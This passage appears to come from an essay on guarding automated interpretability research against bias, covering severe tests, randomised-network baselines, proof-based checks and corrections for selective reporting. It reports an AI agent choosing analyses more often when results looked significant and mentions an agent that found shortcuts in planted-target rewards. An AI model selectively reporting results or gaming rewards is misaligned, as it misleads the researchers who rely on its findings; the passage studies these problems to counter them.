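A test is severe if a false explanation would probably fail it. Requiring a severe test for each main claim would directly counter confirmation bias, because researchers would have to work out what they would observe if the claim were false.

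One simple test is to repeat the analysis on a network that can't contain the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analysis found activity that seemed to predict emotions, because the researchers had run many comparisons without correcting for chance. SAEs, probes and some causal methods can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

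The proposed remedy is to apply the same method to a randomised copy of the network and compare the results. For probes, this removed some false findings and made others look much weaker. The comparison is easy to run, but it is a weak test, because an explanation that passes may describe something the network learned and still get the mechanism wrong.

Fixing the standard in advance also makes a test more severe. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) sets numerical thresholds before the analysis, so that a researcher can't quietly replace a failed claim with a weaker one. This revealed that estimates from attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching, were negatively correlated with the measured effects near the end of training. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) offers formal statistical tests that can evaluate a proposed circuit without a search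 through all the alternatives.

Wu and colleagues used a much stricter test for the networks that combine group elements. They turned each explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. The program can use the explanation to save time, but the minimum must never exceed the network's true accuracy. A wrong or incomplete explanation therefore leads to a weak guarantee or saves no time.

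The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. The calculation ran three times faster than trying every input. The two earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. For the other 55% of the networks, the new explanation is incomplete, or at least hard to turn into a proof. Such proofs are practical only for small networks with precisely defined tasks, so most agents would have to rely on less demanding tests.

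Severe tests take extra experiments, so an agent that ran one for every minor claim would waste much of its budget. Severe tests also can't distinguish between explanations that make the same predictions, as the XOR network shows. In that case, the agent should report every explanation the tests haven't ruled out.

### Other countermeasures and their costs

Having several analysts work on each problem can expose a mistake that one analyst would miss, just as the conflict between the two accounts of the group networks eventually exposed one. But it takes two or three times as much specialist time, and three people who all start with the top activations may be misled by the same illusion.

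Agents are a cheaper source of alternative analyses. Each analysis in Miao and colleagues' experiment took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. The researchers propose using many of these analyses to estimate an "m-value", the probability that a plausible analysis would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. In the human study of immigration, 13.5% of the reported analyses were among the most extreme 5%. An interpretability team could vary the prompts, the ablation baseline and the metric, then check whether its result is typical. But the agents' own biases affect which analyses they consider plausible.

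A developer can also reset an agent and run it again on different samples of the data, which is impossible with a person. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct for selective reporting. They estimate λ, the rate at which an agent chooses an analysis when the sample makes it look favourable, divided by the rate at which it chooses that analysis overall. If the p-value is valid for an analysis planned in advance, then by Bayes' rule:

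corrected p = λ × reported p

In a reanalysis of published data on immigration, GPT-6-Luna chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant, even though it had explicitly tried to limit its search. Multiplying by this ratio, λ, would raise a p-value of 0.03 to 0.07. The method requires many extra runs, an agent whose choices are fairly stable, and a valid p-value, which many interpretability results lack.

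Keeping failed traces counters the habit of preserving only successes, but someone has to label where each one went wrong. Complete records also make selective reporting easier to catch. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) had a language model look for planted or known faults in AI-generated research. The model was 51% accurate with only the final paper, about the same as guessing, and 74% accurate with the logs and code.

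Rewards based on planted ground truth don't depend on whether an agent's choices look human. But developers have to build many varied targets and check the rewards for shortcuts like the ones Circuit Detective's agent found. Human bias can also return through the targets, because designers plant mechanisms they can imagine and describe, and an agent trained on a collection of tidy circuits would learn to expect them.

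Developers should therefore test agents on cases where the usual human guess is wrong. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes one involving modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. A small transformer learned to do this with a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves, rather than by adding the numbers and carrying digits as a person might expect. Researchers understood the method only in retrospect.

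That example is now too well known to test a language model fairly. A developer could train many small networks, ask experts to predict each network's method, and keep the cases where most experts are wrong. Someone would first have to establish the real method, which could take weeks, and publishing the case would make it less useful. The set should also include problems where the obvious guess is right, or the agent may just learn to reject obvious answers. The supposed previous-token head in Pythia-160M shows why the developer should check the experts' labels too.

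### When a habit is a useful shortcut

Some human habits don't need correcting. Vilas and colleagues point out that researchers can't search every possible explanation, so they need assumptions to narrow the search. Strong activations are a quick source of first guesses, and a familiar model such as GPT-2 small lets researchers compare results easily. Preferring simple explanations is also useful because they usually lead to clearer predictions.

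Testing cases that should fit a hypothesis is sometimes the right choice. Jhaveri and colleagues cite a 1987 analysis by Klayman and Ha, which showed that such a test can refute a guess that is too broad. If someone guesses "any increasing numbers" but the rule is "increasing even numbers", then 1, 2, 3 fits the guess and gets the answer no. Similarly, testing an ordinary noun on a head that supposedly copies any word can show that the guess is too broad. But testing only cases that fit the guess can't refute one that is too narrow, because every such case also fits the true rule.

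Méloux and colleagues also discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation only needs to predict or control the model's behaviour. On that view, a simplified account of a circuit can be good enough to fix a fault, even if other accounts fit equally well. But it would be a poor basis for claiming that the model has no other way to produce the behaviour.

To tell whether a habit is a useful shortcut or a bias, a developer could run the same agent with and without it, on the same budget. Some of the planted targets should satisfy the assumption behind the habit and others should violate it. For the habit of reading top activations, one group of features would have the same meaning at all activation strengths and another would change meaning at lower strengths. If the habit is a useful shortcut, the agent needs fewer experiments on the first group and drops the habit on the second when the evidence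 contradicts it. If the agent keeps the habit on the second group and reports a wrong explanation with high confidence, the habit is acting as a bias.

Whether a habit is worth keeping also depends on how often its assumption fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a habit saves 10 experiments when its assumption holds and adds 40 when it fails. The habit breaks even when the assumption fails on 20% of targets, since 0.8 × 10 = 0.2 × 40. If the assumption fails on 10%, the habit saves an average of five experiments per target. But this calculation assumes that the agent eventually notices each failure. A wrong explanation that nobody catches could do far more harm than 40 extra experiments, especially in a safety audit, so the assumption would need to fail much less often for the habit to be worth keeping.
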